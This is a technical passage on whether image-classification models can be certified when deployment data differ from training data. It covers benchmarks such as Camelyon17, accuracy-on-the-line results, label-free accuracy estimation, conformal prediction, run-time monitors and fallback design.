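In the Camelyon17 task from *WILDS*, a model has to decide whether small patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes contain breast cancer that has spread. The 455,954 patches come from five hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing the model's settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

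An ordinary network averaged 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. The shift may not have caused the whole drop, because the fifth hospital's slides might be harder. For some other datasets, Koh and colleagues checked for this by adding data from Q to the training set and testing on Q again. Wheat detection in new countries, for example, rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so the model could learn the new fields once it had seen similar ones.

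*WILDS* includes only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance, so its drops are not typical of all shifts. Koh and colleagues left out several realistic shifts that lowered performance only slightly, including one in recognising objects in driving scenes from different places.

Distribution shifts can compound. In a task that classifies land use from satellite images, accuracy differed little between world regions on images from the same years as the training data, but a gap appeared on images from later years. A developer who tested the changes of region and year separately would have missed this gap.

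### A straight line between two scores

These drops are often surprisingly regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on Q against their accuracy on P. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved its point along the line but not off it.

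The line is straightest after a change of scale that replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), using the same inverse normal function as in randomised smoothing. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce it. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaged over all images, its accuracy is

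Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the new scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on both P and Q. Eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = u · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + v

where u and v depend on the two sets of images but not on the model. This assumes that every model finds the same images hard.

If such a line held reliably, it would be more useful to a certifier than the worst-case bounds from learning theory. Those bounds limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, whereas the line predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old. One such line passes through the best model in Recht and colleagues' study and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. On this line, a model with 1% error on the old images would have about 3% on the new ones, and a model that failed once in a million old images would fail about once in 65,000 new ones. Both figures are extrapolations,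 since no model in that study scored above 83%.

The developer also has to know u and v, which differ from one shift to another. On the original scale, each point gained on the old test brought 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images but 1.7 on a similar remake of CIFAR-10. Fitting the line for a new hospital requires labelled data from that hospital, which the developer could instead use to test the model directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which models agree with one another follows a similar line and can be measured without labels.

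### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained networks of many designs on it, using many random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Among the networks that scored 95% at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Some networks could therefore classify the new slides well, but accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which ones. The spread remained after averaging each design over ten training runs, and heavily varying the training images only reduced it.

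D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that copies of a network that differed only in random seed had similar accuracy on the ordinary test but different accuracy on stress tests such as corrupted images. They called this problem underspecification. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the large set of models that one training procedure could return from the same data. These models rely on different patterns but have similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

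On Camelyon17, if two networks both have 5% error on P, one can have 5% error on Q and the other 50%. This is another case in which R_P alone cannot give a useful bound on R_Q. It is also a reason not to apply a network's test results to a retrained version, even if the code and data are unchanged.

Underspecification varies in severity across datasets. When Koh and colleagues repeated their training runs, scores on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital, but also 5.2 points at the old ones. Across eight of the ten datasets, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points after the shift and 2.0 before it. They suggest that training on several domains and choosing settings on a separate shifted set may have limited underspecification.

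### When a higher score predicts a worse result

In other cases the line slopes downwards, so models that do better on P do worse on Q. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining a shortcut with wrong labels. They used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, gave each image a wrong label with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher accuracy before the shift tended to have lower accuracy after it. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had memorised every label.

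To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the image, and a shift may change many such details at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose it uses k irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size, no total exceeds C, and the shift pushes these features against their weights by γ on average, with a random spread of σ. If C is at most kτγ, an input that received a "yes" before the shift gets a "no" after it with probability at least

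1 − exp(−k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, this probability is at least 71% for 40 irrelevant features and at least 99.97% for 100. More data can make the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. Half the labels were wrong in the satellite experiment, which is extreme, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often. Wrong labels are still common in medicine, where software often extracts labels from written reports, as in the pneumonia study.

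The upward line may also come from the choice of benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a shift can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut harmful. In the earlier example of stars and moons, the rule based on location fails only if the shapes move. If they stay in the same corners but become blurred, a network that uses location may outperform one that uses shape. They also show that a benchmark that meets their conditions for testing shortcuts should not produce a strong upward line, yet most leading benchmarks do.

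Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts inside existing test sets. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for the subset with the most negative correlation and found one of 55,000 X-rays, about 77% of the total, where the correlation was −0.60. Choosing a model for its higher ordinary accuracy would therefore tend to give less accurate results on this subset.

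A search through thousands of images might find a subset like this by luck, so the team chose the images using some models and calculated the correlation using others. The reversal persisted, even when the two groups of models contained different types of network. Random subsets still showed the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. For Camelyon17's fifth hospital, a subset of 60,000 patches, about 40% of the total, had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. For PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest such subset was 6% of the total.

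These subsets are more a warning than a practical test. Finding one takes hundreds of trained models and labels from Q, and the subset may have no simple description. In the X-ray subset, for example, a category of miscellaneous conditions of the lung lining appeared in 68% of cases, against 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the upward trend is "often" an artefact of pooling different kinds of example, but in the published version they write only that it "can be" one.

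### Methods meant to improve robustness

Plain training can pick up shortcuts, so researchers have proposed many alternatives that use the domain labels. CORAL pushes the network's internal features to have the same averages and correlations in every training domain. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss.

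Koh and colleagues compared all three with plain training. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Task and shift | Plain training, comparison without shift | Plain training, after shift | Best of the three methods, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
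| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Program code, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The clear exception among the ten datasets was a task on online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%. The method could give that group more weight because the training data already included it. It cannot do this for a hospital that is missing from the training data.

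Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets and nine methods. Plain training matched the best published results when they implemented it carefully. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that previously reported gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation.

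Part of the difficulty is choosing a method's settings without labels from Q. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until it specifies how to choose them. They got better results by choosing on data from the training domains, while Koh and colleagues did at least as well with a separate shifted domain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models corrected for shortcuts scored much higher on the data used to choose settings than on the final test. For one set of face photographs, choosing on that data led to the wrong setting. Some groups in that data had as few as two examples, which a model can classify correctly by luck.

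Small gains are also hard to separate from differences between laboratories. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists results for recognising animals at new camera sites. Only one of 11 special methods beat the published score for plain training, by 54.4% to 53.0%. When the researchers reran plain training, it scored 48.6%, which is 4.4 points below the published score and about three times the size of that gain.

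*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) offers one reason for the weak results. Many methods make a network's features similar across the training domains, but the features still differ in a new domain. For example, a network can learn to ignore differences between the stains used at three hospitals and still be affected by the stain used at a fourth.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

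The scores from *WILDS* and ImageNetV2 are dated because they come from networks that were small by current standards. More recent methods beat plain training on some older benchmarks. In PACS, a model learns to recognise objects in three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and is then tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 83.8% for plain training and 87.3% for the best method, GMoE.

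GMoE's lead in that average comes from three of the four styles. On sketches, where plain training did second worst, GMoE scored 76.7% and plain training 77.1%. GMoE also divides the network into specialised parts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

A bigger change came from models pretrained on huge collections of web images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify pictures from written descriptions of the classes, with no further training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes CLIP's high accuracy on the standard benchmarks and finds that the domains within each one are not well separated. It concludes that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the models saw the test images during pretraining. The researchers therefore built a harder test that covers more domains and changes the classes.

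The effect of pretraining depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues found that it improved accuracy both before and after the shift. On the satellite images, pretrained networks followed the same line relating the two accuracies as other networks did, but on photographs from new wildlife cameras they followed a different line. The team suggests that pretraining on web photographs may help a network handle unfamiliar camera angles, which matter less for satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead.

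Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the subsets where higher scores on ordinary data had predicted lower scores on shifted data. For these models the correlation was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen both sets of images before, or neither, in which case the test would not compare familiar data with shifted data.

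*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests vision-language models on shortcuts found by examining GPT-4o's errors on multiple-choice questions. The paper acknowledges that this may favour shortcuts typical of GPT-4o's training data. The 2026 benchmark for multimodal models compares nine methods on six datasets under identical conditions and adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs, as when a sensor fails.

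In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Larger training datasets are more likely to include a given shift already. But when the data are secret or too large to search, their size also makes it harder to tell whether a benchmark contains any shift.

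### One hospital is a sample of one

Camelyon17 has hundreds of thousands of patches but only one test hospital. The patches give a precise estimate of accuracy at that hospital, but they provide little information about how much accuracy varies between hospitals, because each hospital counts as a single trial in estimating that variation.

The formula for failure-free testing then applies to hospitals instead of images. To claim with 95% confidence that accuracy would fall below 90% at no more than one hospital in 20, a developer would need to test the model at about 60 hospitals and find accuracy of at least 90% at every one. Those hospitals would have to be drawn at random from all those that might use the model, but hospitals that share data for research are rarely a random sample.

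The choice of domains can also determine whether a failure appears. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) demonstrates this with coloured digits. In two domains the colour usually matches the label, and in a third it usually points the other way. Models trained on the first two fail badly on the third. Adding another domain with the colours reversed brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. The models may still have relied on colour, but the benchmark no longer revealed it.

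A benchmark also does not show how often each shift will occur in use, as Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out. With the Camelyon17 figures, overall accuracy would be 90.9% if a tenth of the patches came from a hospital like the fifth and 81.8% if half did. The developer has to estimate that share from field data.

Benchmarks are more reliable for finding counterexamples than for providing guarantees. The result at the fifth hospital refutes any claim that the ordinary network stays above 90% at new hospitals. Benchmarks can also help a buyer choose between two models for shifts like the ones tested, if the models' scores differ by more than the variation between training runs. But a good score at the fifth hospital would not bound the error at a sixth.

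## Unlabelled field data, conformal prediction and run-time monitors

A hospital considering a model can usually supply thousands of its own unlabelled images. These images come from Q itself, which a benchmark can only approximate. As an earlier section explained, they cannot determine the error rate without some assumption about what has changed, so the reliability of each method below depends on its assumption.

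### Estimating accuracy without labels

Most classifiers give each class a score between 0 and 1, and developers treat the highest score as the model's confidence. A model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time, but after a shift it often isn't. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose a method, average thresholded confidence, that uses confidence only to rank the answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 labelled test images wrong. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that 50 of those images fall below it. If 120 of 1,000 unlabelled images from the new site fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate there is 12%.

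For new photographs of the ImageNet classes, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and for satellite images by 2.7. It was much worse when a class contained kinds of object missing from training, as would happen if a model learned "bird" from some species and was tested on others. On four such datasets, the estimate's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

Some right answers fall below the threshold and some mistakes stay above it, so the estimate is accurate only while these two groups are the same size. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a toy problem with one genuine feature and one shortcut, however much the shortcut's reliability changes. If the genuine feature takes a narrower range of values in deployment, mistakes above the threshold can outnumber right answers below it, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

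The right estimate of a model's error rate also depends on the kind of shift. Suppose half the patients in the test data have pneumonia, and 90% of them have a cloudy X-ray, compared with 20% of the other patients. A model that reports pneumonia whenever the X-ray is cloudy is wrong 15% of the time. At a new site, 76% of X-rays are cloudy, compared with 55% in the test data. Two kinds of shift could explain the increase, and the unlabelled X-rays would look the same under both. If an epidemic has raised the share of patients with pneumonia to 80%, the model's error rate falls to 12%. If patients with cloudy X-rays are as likely to have pneumonia as before, and so are patients with clear ones, the error rate rises to 16.5%.

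Another approach compares models with one another. As the last section described, models' accuracies before and after a shift often fall on a straight line once both are rescaled by Φ⁻¹, but fitting that line requires labels from Q. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same answer. Where the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the agreement line without labels from Q and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on Q from its accuracy on P.

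For the satellite images, the agreement line was

Φ⁻¹(rate on Q) = 0.954 · Φ⁻¹(rate on P) − 0.121

It predicts that a network with 70% accuracy on images from the training years will have 64.8% on later ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 63.2%.

The method needs at least three networks, but they can be copies of one network saved at different points in its training. Baek and colleagues compared a refined version with average thresholded confidence on the same networks. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

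| Shift | Agreement line | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remake of CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Remake of ImageNet | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The agreement line did worst on wildlife photographs and tumours, where accuracy does not follow a line. For the tumours, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement. The developer can see the poor fit in the agreement rates without labels, a warning that thresholded confidence does not provide.

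Even when the agreement line fits well, the accuracy estimate can be wrong. Baek and colleagues found matching slopes only for neural networks, and they do not claim that the pattern is universal. Agreement does not depend on the labels, so a looser standard for diagnosing pneumonia would change the accuracy but not the agreement line. The method also fails when the networks share a shortcut. If they all classify coloured digits by colour alone and the colours are swapped, they will still agree with one another but will all be wrong.

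### A bound and a pass mark

An estimate can be too low, so it cannot serve as a certificate. Rosenfeld and Garg sought an upper bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). For the model h and any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on Q − disagreement on P

If h′ is the true labelling, disagreement with it is error, and Δ is exactly R_Q(h) − R_P(h). The developer cannot calculate this, but can train a critic, a classifier that agrees with h on P and disagrees with it as often as possible on unlabelled inputs from Q. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then

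R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + Δ(h, critic) + an allowance for sampling error

For example, if a model h has 2% error on P, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of inputs from P and 18% of those from Q, the limit is 17% before the allowance. The critic plays the same role as the rivals in the Rejectron algorithm. Because the search covers only classifiers that disagree with h, it can give a tighter bound than a divergence that covers every pair of models.

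The bound is only "almost" provable because nobody can check the condition on the critic without labels from Q. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the condition is reasonable, since nobody chose the true labelling to make h fail. A change in what the labels mean or a poorly trained critic could still violate it. Training has to maximise a smooth stand-in for the discrepancy, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a bad stand-in leads the critic to underestimate the discrepancy. The bound then looks tighter and may be false.

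A buyer may only need to know whether a model is good enough for a particular site. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The developer sets aside some labelled data and fits a simple model that predicts whether each of the classifier's answers is right, using 12 signals such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its top two scores. The developer then averages these predictions to estimate accuracy on the test data and on the buyer's unlabelled data. If the difference between the two estimates rules out a drop larger than an agreed margin, at the 5% significance level, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", so a model does not pass by default when the buyer supplies too little data.

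They tested the filter on satellite images with a margin of zero. It passed none of the roughly 8,400 trials in which accuracy on the buyer's data was more than 3 points below accuracy on the test data, but it passed a few samples with smaller drops. The nearly 29,000 trials reuse 46 samples of images and three trained networks, so they are weaker evidence about a new site than that many independent trials would be.

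The 5% limit on false passes holds only if the developer knows how far the accuracy estimates are off. If they are 5 points too high on the test data and 12 points too high on the buyer's data, a 10-point margin must shrink to 3. Measuring the error on the buyer's data requires labels from the buyer's site, and Pouget and colleagues suggest periodically collecting a small labelled sample. They ran their experiments without correcting the margin. The filter does not cover label shift, and although they present it as a tool for safety-critical fields, they acknowledge that it addresses average accuracy, not the reliability of individual decisions.

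All of these methods are too imprecise to measure very low failure rates. An estimate accurate to within one percentage point would show that a tumour detector's accuracy had fallen from 93% to 70%, but it could not distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 200.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each output instead of estimating overall accuracy. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead. On ten labelled calibration cases that played no part in training, its errors in metres, from smallest to largest, were

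0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.4, 4.0

To cover the true distance at least 80% of the time, the developer multiplies 0.8 by 11 (one more than the number of cases), rounds 8.8 up to 9, and takes the ninth smallest error, 2.4 metres. If the model next estimates 30 metres, the interval runs from 27.6 to 32.4 metres.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the ten old cases and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the ninth-smallest old error with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide. For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of possible labels.

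Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, state the general rule. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 95% coverage in the example, k is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. A finite interval with a miss rate of one in a billion would need about a billion calibration cases, similar to the number of failure-free test cases needed to show a failure rate that low.

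The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a single set of ten cases, there is about a 15% chance that the true coverage is below 70%. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage almost always lies between 87% and 93%.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by giving each calibration case a weight of Q(x)/P(x). Suppose that 30% of the calibration data came from night driving, which produced the three largest errors, and that 60% of driving after deployment will be at night. Each night case then gets a weight of 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each day case 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Starting with the smallest error, the developer adds up the weights until they reach 80% of the total, which includes the new case's weight. The margin rises from 2.4 to 4.0 metres.

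This version needs the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is hard to estimate for images. It also assumes that any input encountered after deployment could have appeared in the calibration data. If it snows after deployment but never snowed during calibration, no weighting can make up for the missing cases.

In 2023, Barber and colleagues bounded how much coverage can be lost when the data are not exchangeable. In the simplest case, where the calibration cases come independently from a distribution P and the new case from Q, the loss is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If 5% of cases under Q are of an entirely new kind, for example, an 80% guarantee becomes 75%. Someone still has to justify the 5% figure, just as they had to set the radius for the certificates from learning theory. The general result also lets the developer weight the calibration cases, using weights fixed in advance,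 for instance to favour recent cases when conditions drift slowly.

### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A system can also use selective prediction, answering only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaving other cases to a person or a simpler system. This helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration alone cannot correct errors in how answers are ranked by confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot be used to choose which answers to withhold. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate confidence scores to hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high.

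An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Developers can set the threshold according to how many false alarms on data from P they will tolerate. Garg and colleagues list several common scores, including the classifier's confidence, the combined uncertainty of several networks, and an estimate of how probable the input is under the training distribution.

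In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that in several settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm that sees only familiar data can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input nearly as well as the best detector in its family. They also found conditions on the distributions and the family of models under which this is possible. A developer would have to argue that such conditions hold for inputs nobody has seen yet.

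Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and it may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains dog-like features. It may also have low confidence on a blurry cat, even though the training data contained many cats. Detectors that measure distance in the network's internal features have a similar flaw, because an input can be far from the training data in those features without being out of distribution. In their analysis, neither larger models nor more data solved these problems.

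Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably detect errors. Pictures from a new camera may be unfamiliar but easy to classify, and concept shift, such as having to drive on the left in Britain, may leave no sign in the inputs.

Some monitors avoid part of this problem by comparing the network's output with known facts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one for aircraft that use a camera to land. A network locates the four corners of the runway in each image and gives an uncertainty for each corner. On unfamiliar images it can give a low uncertainty for a badly wrong location, so the monitor also uses a check adapted from one that GPS receivers use to spot a faulty satellite.

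The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four runway corners predicted by the network. It then calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from that position and orientation, and compares them with the prediction. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation require only six numbers, so the software has two spare values with which it can detect inconsistent predictions.

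To test the check, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output, copying a mistake the network had made. The check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. It gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more correlated, and it misses them entirely if they are all consistent with one another. A network that mistook a parallel taxiway of the same size for the runway would pass, because the four corners would match a possible position of the aircraft.

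### A certified gate after a shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) certify the precision of a gate that withholds doubtful answers. Precision is the share of released answers that are right. If the target is 90%, the developer runs the gate on fresh labelled cases and counts the errors among the answers it releases. The developer issues a certificate only if a gate with a 10% error rate would make that few errors or fewer at most 5% of the time.

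If there are no errors, 29 released answers are enough to certify the gate. A gate with a true error rate of 5% will probably make some errors, and it needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups of cases separately, the developer needs 450 answers from each group. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, each group needs 13,407.

With a stricter target, the gate also releases fewer answers. For a language model that calls software tools, a certified gate could release every call when the target was 70%, 79% of calls when it was 80%, and 17% when it was 90%. All three targets are low by the standards of safety engineering.

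Priye and colleagues studied shifts using requests to a virtual assistant, some of which it could not handle. These out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original data. When their share rose to 30%, the certified gate's precision fell to 75.3%. This is a label shift, so a developer who knows the new label frequencies can correct for it by reweighting the old data.

They then created a concept shift by turning some of the confident right answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Only new labels can reveal or repair such a shift. The results of the repairs were:

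| Shift | Repair | Precision | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, known frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | New labels | no certificate | 0% |

The gate missed its 90% target when it used estimated frequencies. It met the target with known frequencies or new labels, but answered only about half the requests. At 10% severity, it could not be certified in any run and answered no requests, which is safe only if something else can handle them all.

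The developer also has to notice that a shift has happened. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic detected a concept shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes, so users would receive many wrong answers before an alarm. Small samples make such changes hard to see. An increase in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%, for example, is barely larger than the chance variation in 100 labelled cases, which is about 2.2 points.

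### Fresh audits on a power grid

A developer can collect a new sample each time instead of carrying a threshold from old conditions into new ones. Manoharan (2026) did this for electricity grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Operators must check that the failure of any one line will not overload the others. Simulating every possible outage in full after each control decision takes too long, so operators score the outages with a quick approximate formula and skip the full simulation for those that look harmless.

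Manoharan calibrated a threshold on past data from three public test grids so that at most 15% of skipped outages would cause an overload. Under heavier load, 50% to 86% of skipped outages caused an overload on two of the grids. Adjusting the threshold as results came in was not enough. In the stressed state of the largest grid, the formula predicted no overload for 97% of a set of outages that all caused one, and no threshold on its scores could bring the share of skipped outages that caused an overload much below 50%.

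The replacement runs a small audit for every operating point, meaning each new setting of generation and load:

- Software selects outages at random, without looking at the formula's scores, and simulates them in full.
- It tries thresholds in order, starting with the one that skips the fewest outages. It accepts a threshold if the audited outages below it show, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of all outages below it cause an overload.
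- It stops at the first threshold that fails this test, simulates every outage above the last accepted one, and skips the rest.

The guarantee holds after any shift, because the random sample comes from the same outages that the certificate covers. It also holds for any formula, though a poor one leads to more simulations and so takes longer. The limit is slightly higher for the outages that nobody simulated, because they exclude the audited ones. If the audit covers 20% of the outages below the threshold, the limit for the rest rises from 15% to 0.15/0.8, or about 19%.

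In the experiments, at most about 1% of the skipped outages caused an overload, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the simulations. Manoharan also replaced the usual operating policy on one grid with a controller that minimises cost and ignores possible outages. With the old threshold, 16.6% of the skipped outages caused an overload under this controller. The audited version reduced this share to 4.3%, but it had to simulate 84% of the outages.

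Few applications can copy this directly. The grid has a trusted simulator that gives a correct answer in about 12 milliseconds, and each operating point supplies hundreds of cases at once. For an X-ray, the correct answer may require a second doctor or a further test. The 15% allowance is also generous for a rule meant to protect against any single outage. With an allowance of 1%, the method had to simulate every case on the two smaller grids and 76% of cases on the largest. Manoharan recommends the method for screening, but not as a replacement for full checks where policy requires them.

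Hospitals could use a slower form of the same idea, with doctors labelling a random sample of images at each new site. If the model got about 300 in a row right, that would put an upper bound of 1% on its error rate there (calculated in an earlier section). The bound would hold until the scanner or the patients changed.

### What the fallback has to do

A run-time monitor, which watches a model's inputs or outputs and triggers a warning or a fallback, changes the claim that a developer has to certify. The claim is no longer that the model is right, but that the system is right or hands over in time. If a correct answer does no harm, then

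P(harm) ≤ P(model wrong and no alarm) + P(alarm and fallback fails)

Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the monitor catches 99% of those errors. The monitor raises an alarm in 5% of all cases, and the fallback fails after one alarm in 1,000. The bound on the system's failure rate is then 0.0001 + 0.00005, or about one case in 6,700, compared with one in 100 for the model alone.

A shift can change all of these numbers. If the model's error rate rises to 10% and the monitor catches only 80% of the new kinds of error, the first term alone becomes 2%. If alarms rise to 60% of cases, the second term grows twelvefold. The fallback may also run out of capacity. A radiology department staffed to read 5% of its images by hand cannot suddenly read 60%.

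A monitor that needs hundreds of cases before it raises an alarm can justify withdrawing a model, but it cannot prevent the next mistake. To prevent it, the monitor must raise an alarm from the current input while there is still time to act. If a driver takes five seconds to regain control, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time.

The fallback also has to work in the conditions that made the model fail. A second network that uses the same camera and training data may fail on the same foggy road. Braking to a stop requires far less perception than driving, so it is easier to verify, but stopping in a fast lane creates other dangers.

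Some systems have no simple safe action, so they hand over to another learned controller as a backup. Tabbara and colleagues studied such a system, in which a learned function predicts how far the system would stay from failure if the backup took over. They used conformal prediction to set a margin for overestimation, which is subtracted from the prediction. The backup takes control when the result is zero or less. It can also fail, since it is just the best controller the developers have.

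Switching to the backup also changes which situations the system meets, so the calibration cases and the new ones may no longer be exchangeable. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second calibration, in which the complete system runs from new starting points and each run counts as a single case. The guarantee then covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. It still requires starting points drawn from deployment conditions, which the developer has to obtain before deployment.

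## Opacity and what interpretability adds

A monitor can catch some of a model's mistakes even if nobody knows why the model makes them. Critics of opaque models argue that this isn't enough for deployment, because nobody can say which shifts will make a model fail without knowing which features it uses.

This argument has an exact form. Suppose a model's answer depends on the input only through some features s(x), so that f(x) = g(s(x)). Then

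R_Q(f) = E_Q[loss(g(s(x)), y)]

and the risk depends on Q only through the joint distribution of those features and the correct outputs. Any shift that leaves this distribution unchanged is harmless. If a pneumonia model used only the appearance of the lungs, a new style of hospital marker could not affect it, and the developer would not have to worry about how far markers might change.

To rely on this, the developer must establish that the model uses nothing else on any input it could receive. A picture of what mattered in ten X-rays cannot establish that. It might help the developer find a shortcut or choose which shifts to test, both of which are easier than proving a bound.

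### Models that people can read

One response is to avoid opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation added after training cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

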